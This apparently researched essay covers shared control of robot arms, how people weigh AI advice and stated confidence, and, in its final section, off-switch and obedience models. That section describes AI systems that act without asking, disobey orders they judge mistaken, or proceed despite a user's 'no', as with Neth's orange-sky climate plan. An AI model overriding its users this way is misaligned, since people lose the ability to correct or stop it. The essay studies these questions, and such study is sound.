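In *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies*, Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice (2021) similarly trained a robot to give the person more control where the possible routes diverge. They tested it only with simulated people.

### Faster but less popular

Javdani and colleagues first compared their expected-cost method with distance-based blending by having ten people with robotics experience pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. People were faster with the expected-cost method and used the joystick less. Yet they tended to prefer blending, with an average answer of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer the expected-cost method). One participant admitted to being faster with the expected-cost method but said, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own." The preference could be due to chance in such a small group, but people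 clearly felt more in control with blending.

Part of the problem may be that the person usually can't see which goal the robot has inferred. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) describes two displays that would show this. One draws a box around the robot's best guess, and the other draws boxes around all the candidates, with a confidence score for each.

The expected-cost method was more popular on a harder task. Javdani and colleagues recruited 23 people without disabilities to position a fork above one of three bites of food, using a joystick that controlled two kinds of movement at a time. People succeeded more often and finished faster with the expected-cost method than with blending or without help, and they ranked it above blending. Eight of the 22 people included in the results never needed to switch what the joystick controlled.

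Blending was not significantly better than no help in success, speed or the number of switches. Its predictor's confidence was too low for it to help 69% of the time, and took 29.4 seconds on average to rise high enough. By then people had done the hardest part, turning the fork to point downwards, which was the same whichever bite they wanted. This is strong evidence for Javdani and colleagues' objection, at least for tasks that start the same way whatever the goal.

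The study also included a robot that did everything itself, including choosing the bite. This was the fastest method, but people tended to prefer steering without help, although that difference could be due to chance. One person complained that the robot "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". Wanting to choose the bite is a good reason to prefer a slower method, and measuring speed doesn't capture it.

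The expected-cost method accounts for uncertainty about which bite the person wants, but not about where the bite is. If the camera had located a bite slightly wrongly, the robot kept pulling the fork back to the wrong spot while the person tried to correct it.

In a third study, 28 people tied ribbons around boxes while a robot stamped the same boxes. The study did not involve blending commands, but the robot still had to guess which box the person would go to next and avoid it. With the expected-cost method, people spent less time waiting and less time in collision with the robot than when the robot predicted their next box and then committed to one of its own. The total time did not clearly improve, because a robot that has committed to one box can plan a more efficient movement.

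### Keeping a share for the person

A designer can also limit the damage from a wrong guess by never giving the machine full control. In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025) capped the machine's share of control at 0.8. They asked 18 people to grasp an object behind and between two others. One version of the system could only choose between the two objects in front, so it always predicted a wrong goal with high confidence. People were slower with this version than without help, and none of them preferred it. They rated their frustration with it at 5.3 out of 7, compared with 1.6 without help.

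Belsare and colleagues say that people could finish the task only because of the cap, but the cap alone is not enough. If the person and the robot push in opposite directions at the same speed, with shares of 0.2 and 0.8, the arm still moves in the robot's direction at 0.6 of that speed. The system's confidence measure probably helped too. It weighted closeness to an object at 0.7 and agreement with the joystick at 0.3, so when the arm was right beside an object, pushing hard against the robot lowered the system's confidence from 1 to 0.4 and reduced the robot's share.

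Giving the system better information worked better than the cap. Another version used a camera on the robot's wrist to find all three objects, and most people preferred it. But three of the 18 people preferred steering without help in every task, including one where a version of the system had been given all the goals.

### When the person and the robot disagree

Many newer robots have no list of goals. They use a model that turns camera images, and sometimes a written instruction, directly into movements. Designers can then set the shares by how far the person's command agrees with the model's. In Zhou and colleagues' system the machine's share is

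1/(1 + e^(−6c))

where c is the cosine of the angle between the two commands. The share is almost 1 when they point the same way, 0.5 when they are at right angles and almost 0 when they are opposite. Zhou and colleagues compared this rule with equal shares and with giving the person full control. In all three cases the robot worked alone whenever the person left the joystick still. Fourteen people took part, 13 of whom also used a real arm.

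| Who controls the arm | Success in simulation | Success on a real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Person alone | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Equal shares while the person steers | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| Shares set by agreement | 75.0% | 67.2% |
| Person has full control while steering | 65.5% | 77.4% |

In simulation, splitting control equally did no better than the person alone, probably because one task required a long movement directly against the robot's. On the real arm, all three rules beat the person alone, but the differences among the rules may be due to chance. Most of the benefit on the real arm seems to have come from letting the person step in and out, which every rule allowed.

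Zhou and colleagues also tested the system with a man with quadriplegia who was an expert at steering robot arms. With shared control of the real arm, he finished 15.5% faster and succeeded just as often as when he steered by himself, but he found sharing control harder work and preferred to steer alone.

None of these rules uses the model's own confidence, and Zhou and colleagues warn that their system can fail when the model is confidently wrong. Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, add a measure of confidence based on how closely the current situation resembles the model's training data. It therefore reflects whether the robot is likely to know what to do, whereas the earlier measures were about what the person wants. The machine's share is f(agreement) × f(confidence), with

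f(w) = 1/(1 + e^(−10(w − M − 0.5)))

where M is how hard the person pushes, from 0 to 1. The person's share rises if she disagrees with the robot, if the robot is in an unfamiliar situation or if she pushes harder.

| Agreement | Robot's confidence | Push | Person's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Almost 1 |

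The system calculates separate shares of control for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation, so the person can correct the height of the hand while the robot keeps steering it across the table. At each step, the system moves each share only halfway to its new value, which gives the person time to react.

Smith and colleagues used blending to train robots. Normally, a person corrects a robot's mistake by taking full control, and the robot learns from the recording. They instead blended the person's commands with the robot's during corrections. After five rounds of training by experts, the robot scooped almonds successfully in 50% of trials, compared with 15% for the usual method, and put a can in a cupboard in 70%, compared with 40%. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, but blending had the higher success rate after every round on both tasks. In a separate study, 14 novices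 finished the tasks faster with blending but did not find them noticeably less work.

Blending the person's control with the robot's may matter more than the exact rule for doing so. On a simulated coffee-making task, the robot's success rate after three rounds was 27% with the full rule, 15% with fixed equal shares and 5% when the person took full control. Smith and colleagues conclude that blending was the main cause of the improvement. The full rule had a clearer advantage in response time, with the arm beginning to follow the person's command within about 0.2 seconds, compared with 1.15 seconds for equal shares.

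## How people respond to recommendations and stated confidence

Most recommendations leave people time to decide how far to follow them, unlike the movements a robot arm adds under shared control. Decades of psychological research have found that people usually go less than halfway toward what is recommended.

### Weight of advice

In a judge-adviser experiment, a participant (the judge) makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final one. The weight of advice is the share of the gap to the advice that the judge closes:

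weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate)/(advice − initial estimate)

If the doctor changes her dose from 50 units to 46 after the program recommends 40, her weight of advice is (46 − 50)/(40 − 50) = 0.4. A weight of 0 means she ignored the program, and a weight of 1 means she adopted its dose.

Across 129 datasets with 17,296 participants, people gave advice an average weight of 0.39. Some unpublished studies appear to be missing, which suggests that the true figure is a little lower. Participants gave a weight of 0.48 to advisers they had reason to think were good, 0.37 to advisers they knew nothing about, and 0.32 to advisers they had reason to think were poor. The difference between the last two figures could be due to chance.

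Two equally good, independent estimates deserve equal weight, so psychologists describe an average weight of 0.39 on advice as egocentric discounting, a tendency to favour one's own estimate. This does little harm when the adviser is no more accurate than the person advised. If the doctor's and the program's errors both had a standard deviation of 10 units, a weight of 0.39 on the program's estimate would give an expected squared error of 52, compared with 50 for an equal split. The harm is much greater when the adviser is more accurate. With the program's standard deviation at 5 again, a weight of 0.39 gives an expected squared error of 41, about double the 20 from the ideal weight of 0.8 and worse than using the program alone.

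The average weight people give to advice can also hide whether they declined it, adopted it or compromised. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues separated these three strategies in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, which analysed more than 100,000 responses from 49 studies. People compromised most often overall and seldom adopted advice outright, but in some studies they declined it more often than they compromised.

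Whether people compromise or pick one estimate affects accuracy. Ten doctors could put an average weight of 0.4 on a program's recommendation because all of them gave 46 units, or because four gave the program's 40 and six gave their own 50. If the standard deviation of the errors were 5 for the program and 10 for the doctors, the expected squared error would be 40 if they all compromised and 70 if each picked one of the two doses, because compromise lets independent errors partly cancel.

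### Why people favour their own estimates

People know the reasons for their own estimates but usually not for the adviser's. They may also start from their own number and adjust too little, or overestimate their own judgment.

We can't tell from a low weight alone which of these caused it. Suppose the doctor's errors have a standard deviation of 10 units and the program's have a standard deviation of 5. She will give the program a weight of 0.5 if she believes her own standard deviation is 5, or if she judges herself correctly but believes the program's is 10. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) separated the two mistakes in a study of fact-checking. People responded too little to the AI's predictions, more because they were overconfident in their own information than because they distrusted the AI. Advertising a program's accuracy may therefore do less to correct underuse of it than showing doctors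 how often they are wrong themselves.

People also fail to adjust the weight they give advice from case to case. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, calls this naïve advice weighting: a person gives an algorithm the same weight whether or not she has information that it lacks. Suppose the doctor has seen one patient's untouched meals, so her errors for him have a standard deviation of only 3 units. For another patient she has only the chart, and the standard deviation is 10. The ideal weights on the program are 0.26 and 0.8. If she uses 0.5 for both, her weight is close to their average, but she relies on the program too much for the first patient and too little for the second. Her expected squared errors are then 8.5 and 31, compared with 6.6 and 20 at the ideal weights.

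In a study by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), radiologists gave too little weight to an AI system's predictions and ignored the overlap between its information and their own. Ignoring the overlap makes the underweighting worse if the AI is more accurate than the radiologist, because the radiologist thinks her opinion adds more than it does. If the AI is less accurate, the two mistakes partly cancel.

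### Advice from AI systems

Some experiments have found that people rely less on an algorithm than on a person, even when the algorithm does better. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. But *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found in six experiments that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person.

Recent experiments suggest that people give fairly similar weight to advice from AIs and from humans. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people each made 32 forecasts with advice from a company's AI, a personal AI or a human expert. The fitted weights were 0.65 for the company's AI and 0.55 for each of the others, with a plausible range of 0.37 to 0.71 for the human expert. The weight of advice, calculated after dropping cases where the advice was close to the person's own forecast, was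 lower, at 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the human expert. A gap of 0.1 between two studies may therefore reflect only how the researchers calculated the weight. When people received advice from both AIs, they gave about a third of the weight to their own forecast.

The weight of advice can also be misleading because some people would have changed their answer anyway on a second look. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, avoided this problem by giving people different advice at random. They asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among 11 products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each participant then saw either an aggressive or a conservative portfolio recommended by an AI system and could revise their choices. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over to the final portfolios. If a hospital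 recommended 40 units to a random half of its doctors and 60 to the rest, the same response would leave the two groups' average doses 7.4 units apart.

In the pension experiment, 81% of participants revised their portfolios, and 95% of those who did moved towards the recommendation, typically by about half of the suggested change. A short explanation of the recommendation made no detectable difference. The advice changed how much risk people took but did not detectably improve their return for that risk, so following it more closely would not clearly have been wiser. Participants whose initial portfolios were less efficient than the recommended one made larger revisions but did not end up significantly closer to it.

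Advice about what to value may have less effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person, and some with nobody. The experiment had 572 participants, including the advisers. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed how much they gave. Similarly, a doctor who adjusts a dose towards a program's estimate may be unwilling to change how she weighs the harm of low glucose against that of high glucose.

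### An adviser's confidence

*Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) tested whether an adviser can gain influence just by sounding sure. Participants guessed people's body weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. An adviser, who had supposedly seen the whole body, then gave a ten-pound range and stated either about 95% or about 30% confidence in it. The researchers set the adviser's accuracy separately, so stated confidence did not predict whether the adviser was right.

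In a second study of 377 people, some learned after each photograph whether the adviser had been right, some could give up a lottery ticket to find out, and some never found out. The table shows how far people moved toward the advice, as a share of the gap between their initial answer and the advice.

| Feedback on the adviser | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
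| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

Without feedback, people moved nearly all the way towards the confident adviser, and accuracy made no difference. With free feedback, accuracy mattered: people moved 82% of the way towards accurate advisers and 53% of the way towards inaccurate ones. The effect of confidence in that condition could be due to chance.

Participants had some reason to follow the confident adviser. Outside the laboratory, confident people are right somewhat more often, and participants could not have known that the researchers had removed this connection. Their choices about buying feedback are harder to defend. An undetected error does more damage when it comes from a confident adviser, because that adviser has more influence, yet only 35% of participants with a confident adviser ever paid to check, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one.

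People can sometimes judge an adviser without being told the right answers, by comparing the advice with their own answers. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2019) had people decide which of two boxes held more dots, then hear from advisers who differed in accuracy and in how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Participants could tell the better advisers from the worse ones even without this feedback. Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that when people feel sure of their own answer, they trust an adviser who agrees with them and distrust one who disagrees.

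This works only if the errors are independent. If the judge is right with probability a and the adviser with probability b, and there are two possible answers, they agree with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

A judge who is right 70% of the time will agree with an independent adviser who is right 90% of the time on only 66% of questions. An adviser who copies the judge's mistakes will agree on all of them but is right only 70% of the time. The doctor and the program read the same records, so she could easily come to trust it because it agrees with her even when she is wrong.

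Feedback also helps people adjust for a program whose confidence is consistently too high or too low. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people an AI system's answers and confidence and asked them to judge whether each answer was right. The system was right half the time, and its confidence was the only useful clue. Over 50 questions with immediate feedback, participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 87% with an overconfident system and from 62% to 86% with a better-calibrated one. An ideal observer would have reached 97%.

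When high confidence meant that the system was probably wrong, accuracy rose only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of participants never really learned the pattern. People seem to expect higher confidence to mean that the system is more likely to be right, and they correct for overstated or understated confidence more easily than for a reversed relationship.

### Displaying a program's confidence

Showing people an AI's confidence has had mixed effects on their decisions. Rejecting a doubtful recommendation helps only if the person has a better answer. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises an experiment by Zhang and co-workers in which confidence scores made people more likely to accept high-confidence recommendations than low-confidence ones. Their decisions did not improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI.

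The source of the confidence figure also matters. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could search the web before deciding. One group saw no measure of uncertainty. The others saw uncertainty shown for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning, or as shading on each word.

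| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 66% | 4.25 |
| The whole answer | 66% | 62% | 4.09 |
| Each step | 67% | 65% | 3.96 |
| Each word | 73% | 65% | 4.16 |

None of the displays clearly changed how often people were right. Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often. Showing uncertainty for each step made them less sure of their answers, but they also checked less, searching the web on 25% of questions instead of 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people may have treated the display as a substitute for their own checking.

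The confidence information people saw may have been poor, so these results do not show that people ignore good confidence information. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately left the model's confidence estimates unadjusted, and they point out that such estimates are often too high when the answer is wrong. Showing confidence can't help people tell right answers from wrong ones unless it tends to be higher for the right ones. In Li and Steyvers's earlier dot-counting experiment it was, and people gained a good deal from seeing it.

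Expressing uncertainty in words has similar problems. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* also describes a result in which hedged answers lowered people's confidence and made them accept fewer answers, without improving their accuracy. The wording may matter too. Villavicencio and colleagues cite work by Kim and co-workers in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

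An AI's certainty also affects how sure people feel about their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale when the AI was highly certain than when it was not. The effect was modest, with certainty accounting for about 12% of the variation left after allowing for other factors (partial eta squared = 0.12). Whether the AI was right had a smaller effect (0.03), and explanations had no detectable effect.

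AI advice can remove a useful doubt. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice cut the share of "I don't know" answers by 16 percentage points in one study, and adding stakes did not clearly change that. A doctor who admits that she doesn't know can order a blood test, but she may not order one if the program's answer removes her doubt without resolving the reason for it.

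People's confidence in their own answers also affects how much they rely on AI. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had 27 students solve visual puzzles, rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5, and then see an AI system's answer. In the 206 cases where the two answers differed, students switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they had rated their confidence at 1 and 35.9% of the time when they had rated it at 5. Each extra point of confidence lowered the odds of switching by about 42%.

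That pattern is appropriate if the students' confidence reflected how often they were right, but harmful otherwise. Cohen and colleagues looked for the relationship only after collecting the data, and they caution that resisting advice is good only when the advice is wrong. Other results suggest that the AI's confidence influences people less than their own does. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions alongside AI systems, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers, though the quality of its explanation changed how much its confidence mattered.

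### Why agreement is a poor measure of reliance

A hospital might track how often its doctors agree with the program. Agreement is easy to count, but it includes doses the doctor would have chosen anyway, and it doesn't distinguish between accepting a good dose and accepting a bad one.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that tried to do better. About half used what they call the traditional view, which counts over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right advice). Most of the rest used a method from 2023 by Schemmer and co-workers, which records the person's answer before the advice and looks only at cases where one party was right and the other wrong. It has two measures:

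- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, out of those where she was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which she kept the right answer, out of those where she was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Suppose four doctors each choose between 40 and 50 units for 100 patients. Each doctor and the program are both right for 60 patients and both wrong for 10. Only the program is right for 20, and only the doctor is right for the other 10.

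| Doctor | Agreement | Right doses | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the program | 100% | 80 | 100% | 0% |
| Never changes her mind | 70% | 70 | 0% | 100% |
| Switches for 17 patients, usually rightly | 87% | 83 | 75% | 80% |
| Switches for 17 patients, almost at random | 87% | 77 | 60% | 50% |

The last two doctors agree with the program equally often, but one is right about six more patients. The doctor who always agrees with the program is right about fewer patients than the one who chooses well when to switch.

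Both measures are limited, though, because they judge each decision by its outcome. The doctor who always follows the program has a relative self-reliance of zero. But if she cannot tell when the program is wrong, following it is her best policy, and she gets more doses right than the doctor who switches almost at random. Raees and Papangelis would call her behaviour compliance, because they define appropriate reliance as being able to tell right advice from wrong and acting on the difference. That definition describes a skill well, but it is a poor test of whether someone made a reasonable decision. Neither measure accounts for an overdose being worse than an underdose.

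In a less common approach, the dominance view, researchers assess whether the AI's influence made the final decision better or worse. Raees and Papangelis note that the field has not settled on one approach, and that 20 of the 22 studies used people with no expertise in the task. All of these measures require a right answer. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that a language model's answer may be partly right, and that advice about a relationship or a career may have no agreed standard.

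It is useful to report the two kinds of case separately when a right answer exists. Cohen and colleagues ran two further experiments, one with 100 people solving visual puzzles and one with 80 people answering logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on six of every ten questions. The table shows some of the conditions, each with 20 people. Accuracy for the visual puzzles with explanations is calculated from the other two columns.

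| Task and what people saw | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, AI's explanation | 84% | 16% | 57% |
| Visual puzzles, AI's probabilities | 76% | 38% | 61% |
| Logic questions, answer only | 63% | 28% | 49% |
| Logic questions, AI's probabilities | 55% | 35% | 47% |
| Logic questions, AI's explanation | 89% | 48% | 73% |

For the visual puzzles, the differences between displays could be due to chance. For the logic questions, explanations clearly helped, probably because people could follow a verbal argument and spot where it failed. Probabilities helped little there because the AI often assigned very high ones to wrong answers. Even with explanations, people missed more than half of the AI's mistakes.

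### Overrides at work

In an experiment, the researcher knows the right answer, but in a court or a shop, usually only the result of the chosen option is visible. This makes it hard to tell whether someone who overrode a recommendation used private information or made a mistake.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges to compare judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have done, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better, and seemed to make more use of relevant private information and react less to striking events.

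Fear of blame is unlikely to explain the poor overrides. A judge who expects a penalty for overriding should do so only when very sure, which ought to make the remaining overrides better than average. Because some judges override better than others, a court that banned all overrides would lose some good decisions. If it could not identify the best judges in advance, however, it would gain more from the ban than it lost.

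Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers could still hire a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one. Among managers with similar groups of applicants, those who made more of these exceptions had hires who stayed for less time on average. If managers made exceptions mainly because they had information the test lacked, those who made more of them should have had hires who stayed longer. The comparison is between managers, so it doesn't show that any particular exception was a mistake. A manager may also have cared about something other than how long people stayed.

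Evidence from shops is more favourable to some overrides. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a car parts retailer whose software recommended which products to stock. Letting merchants override it reduced profits by about 6% overall, but their overrides raised profits on products whose sales were still growing. Past sales are the least reliable guide for software predicting demand for such products, so merchants' private information should be most useful there. Price overrides are harder to judge. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) studied managers at the fashion retailer Zara who often departed from recommended clearance prices. Sales records show only what a garment earned at the manager's price. Its revenue at the recommended price has to be estimated with a model of demand, which may share the software's mistakes.

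### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. They did better than people without AI, but often by less than if they had simply accepted the AI's answers. Combinations tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Losses were concentrated in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains.

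AI systems have improved greatly since those experiments, so the AI now outperforms the person more often. On this evidence, that should make losses more common when people keep the final say. Later studies suggest two ways to avoid these losses. The first is to give people something to contribute. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, people could look things up, and they were right on 62% to 66% of questions although the AI was right on only half. The experiment had no group without AI, so we can't tell how much the AI added. The gain is clearer in Cohen and colleagues' study of logic questions, where people who read the AI's explanations were right 73% of the time, compared with 60% for the AI alone.

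The other way is to divide the cases between people and the AI. Agarwal and Moehring found that the best policy was to let the AI decide when it was confident and to give people the uncertain cases along with its prediction, though showing the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases. The study of radiologists similarly concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the information better, most cases should go to either a person or the AI alone. For the visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues calculated that accepting the AI's answer when its top two probabilities were far apart, and otherwise keeping the person's, would have raised accuracy from 61% to 70%. They worked out this rule afterwards on the same answers, so a new group would probably gain less.

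### The departures that recur

People depart from the ideal weights mainly by adjusting too little for who knows more about the case at hand. They give roughly the same weight to every recommendation, which is too little when the adviser knows much more, as with most bail algorithms, and too much when the person has seen something the adviser missed. This is why experiments support both of the complaints often made about people, that they ignore AI and that they trust it blindly.

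People tend to treat agreement as confirmation even when both parties have used the same evidence, and to accept an adviser's stated confidence when it is difficult to check. A doctor who sees a program recommend a dose of 40 units could make both mistakes, because she and the program use the same records and she rarely learns which dose was right. A hospital could help her most by recording the dose she would choose before she sees the program's, and later showing her which kinds of patients each had dosed more accurately.

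## When an AI system should defer to people

Suppose the dosing program now controls an insulin pump. It recommends 40 units, and the doctor enters 50. The program's errors are half the size of hers, so a pump that aimed only for the most accurate dose would deliver close to 40 despite her order. But she may have chosen 50 because she knows that the patient wants tight blood sugar control and accepts some risk of low blood sugar. An AI system meant to serve people therefore has a reason to do as they say when it doesn't know exactly what they want, though how strong that reason is remains disputed.

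### The off-switch game

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses a hotel booking to illustrate why an AI system should defer to a person when it is unsure what she wants. An AI assistant could book an expensive hotel for its user, but it doesn't know how much she would like the hotel. It considers every value between −40 and 60 equally likely, and not booking is worth 0. Booking without asking is therefore worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first and she judges correctly, there is a 60% chance that she accepts, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, and a 40% chance that she declines, which is worth 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average.

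*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person either approve it or switch the robot off. The paper proves that a robot that aims only to serve the person never does worse by asking her, provided she always judges correctly, and does strictly better if the action might be either good or bad for her. This is because the robot can infer from her refusal that the action would have been bad. If it treated her refusals as uninformative, like a power cut caused by lightning, it would have no reason to leave the off switch working.

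This result requires the AI to be uncertain about what the person wants. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) reached the same conclusion with machine-learning models that infer a person's tastes from her choices, for example between risottos with different amounts of butter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, so more uncertainty is not always better. An assistant that discarded what it knew about its user would readily ask her about hotels but would be bad at finding one worth proposing.

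According to *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), the result also assumes that the robot is already trying to serve the person, and building such a robot is itself an unsolved problem.

### When the user makes mistakes

Now suppose the user gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether or not she would like the hotel. Asking is then worth

0.6 × 30 × (1 − ε) + 0.4 × (−20) × ε = 18 − 26ε

Asking is worth more than the 10 from booking only while her error rate, ε, is below 8/26, or about 0.31. The more confident the assistant is that she would like the hotel, the fewer mistakes it takes to make asking worse than booking. If the assistant's estimate is uniform from −a to b, with b ≥ a, the limit on ε is a²/(a² + b²).

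| Assistant's estimate | Value of booking | Value of asking a user who never errs | Asking is better if she errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 to 50 | 0 | 12.5 | 50% |
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −25 to 75 | 25 | 28.1 | 10% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |

The last row comes from *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025). Neth points out that for any user error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident assistant will book without asking. He also distinguishes deferring to the user from listening to her. An assistant that maximises expected value can't expect to do worse by hearing her answer before it decides. But if she errs 2% of the time, the assistant in the last row would book even after hearing "no", so listening to her doesn't protect her.

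A fixed error rate is a pessimistic assumption, because people seldom misjudge a hotel they would hate. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model of human error, the user approves a booking worth U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 10, she approves 73% of hotels worth 10 to her and 98% of those worth 40. In Russell's example, she would err on about 14% of bookings, mostly ones that matter little to her, so asking her is worth 16.5. It would be worth 14.4 if the same error rate applied to every booking.

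Asking must also bother the user little or not at all. With a user who never errs, Russell's assistant should book without asking if the interruption would bother the user by more than 8. For the assistant in the last row, the limit is 0.5. Neth adds that some AI systems may not value information at all. Decision rules that give extra weight to the worst outcome can favour avoiding evidence that might mislead, and a system that isn't certain to update its beliefs correctly can have reason to turn down free evidence.

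Neth's most serious objection is that when people can err, whether the assistant defers depends on the probabilities it initially assigns to what they want. Those are probably as hard to get right as a full list of what people want, and Russell's approach appeals to designers because they can't write that list. Neth imagines an AI system that is confident in a plan to stop climate change that would also turn the sky orange permanently. If the system thinks people might answer wrongly, it may carry out the plan without asking.

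### Obeying orders or inferring preferences

When people make mistakes, an assistant that understands them well can serve them better by sometimes disobeying. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order each round and then chooses its own action. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, such as a hotel's price and quietness. The person knows the weights, but the robot must infer them from her orders.

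They proved that the best robot obeys every order if and only if the person never errs. If the person sometimes errs, a robot that acts on its average estimate of how much she values each feature does at least as well in every round as one that always obeys. Suppose a user picks the better of two hotels 80% of the time. After hundreds of choices, the assistant knows how she trades price against quiet and can pick the better one almost every time, so always obeying her would do nearly 20 percentage points worse. The more mistakes a person makes, the more the robot eventually gains by inferring what she wants, although it also learns more slowly from her orders.

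Deferring at the right times depends on the AI system having the right model of the person. Suppose a user in a wheelchair tells an assistant to book a hotel that is more expensive and noisier than another, and the assistant's model includes price and quiet but not step-free access. If the assistant assumes she prefers cheap, quiet hotels, no weighting of price and quiet can explain her order, so it treats the order as a mistake and books a hotel she can't enter. A dosing program without data on meals would make the same error if a doctor lowered a dose because her patient had stopped eating.

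In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots whose models of human preferences lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than always-obedient robots. Designers who are unsure what people care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

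Milli and colleagues also suggest a way for the robot to detect a missing feature. One common inference method picks the weights that make the person's orders most probable. If the model is complete, a robot using this method should agree with nearly any single order taken alone, because some set of weights will usually justify it. The robot can obey for a trial period, ten orders in their simulation, and count how many it would have agreed with. If it would have disagreed with many, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. This check preserved most of the benefit of obedience when features were missing and lost nothing when they weren't.

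The simulated people made random mistakes. Real people also make consistent ones, which an assistant can easily take for preferences. For example, if someone always books hotels too late and overpays, an assistant might conclude that they like expensive hotels.

### When the assistant knows something the user doesn't

Even a user who never errs can be the wrong person to decide if the assistant has information that it can't pass on. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has code for deleting some files. The user knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. The four combinations of system version and code type are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

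| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user can't tell which code it has. Her best policy is to say yes only if she has version 2.0, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. It is better for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and ask only about modern code. The user then knows that any code she is asked about is modern, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

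The assistant bypasses her here even though both want the same thing and she is perfectly rational. It can avoid this by telling her which code it has. She can then approve exactly the two good combinations, which is worth (3 + 5)/4 = 2, and the assistant has no reason to act alone. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an assistant can always defer if it can communicate everything it has observed.

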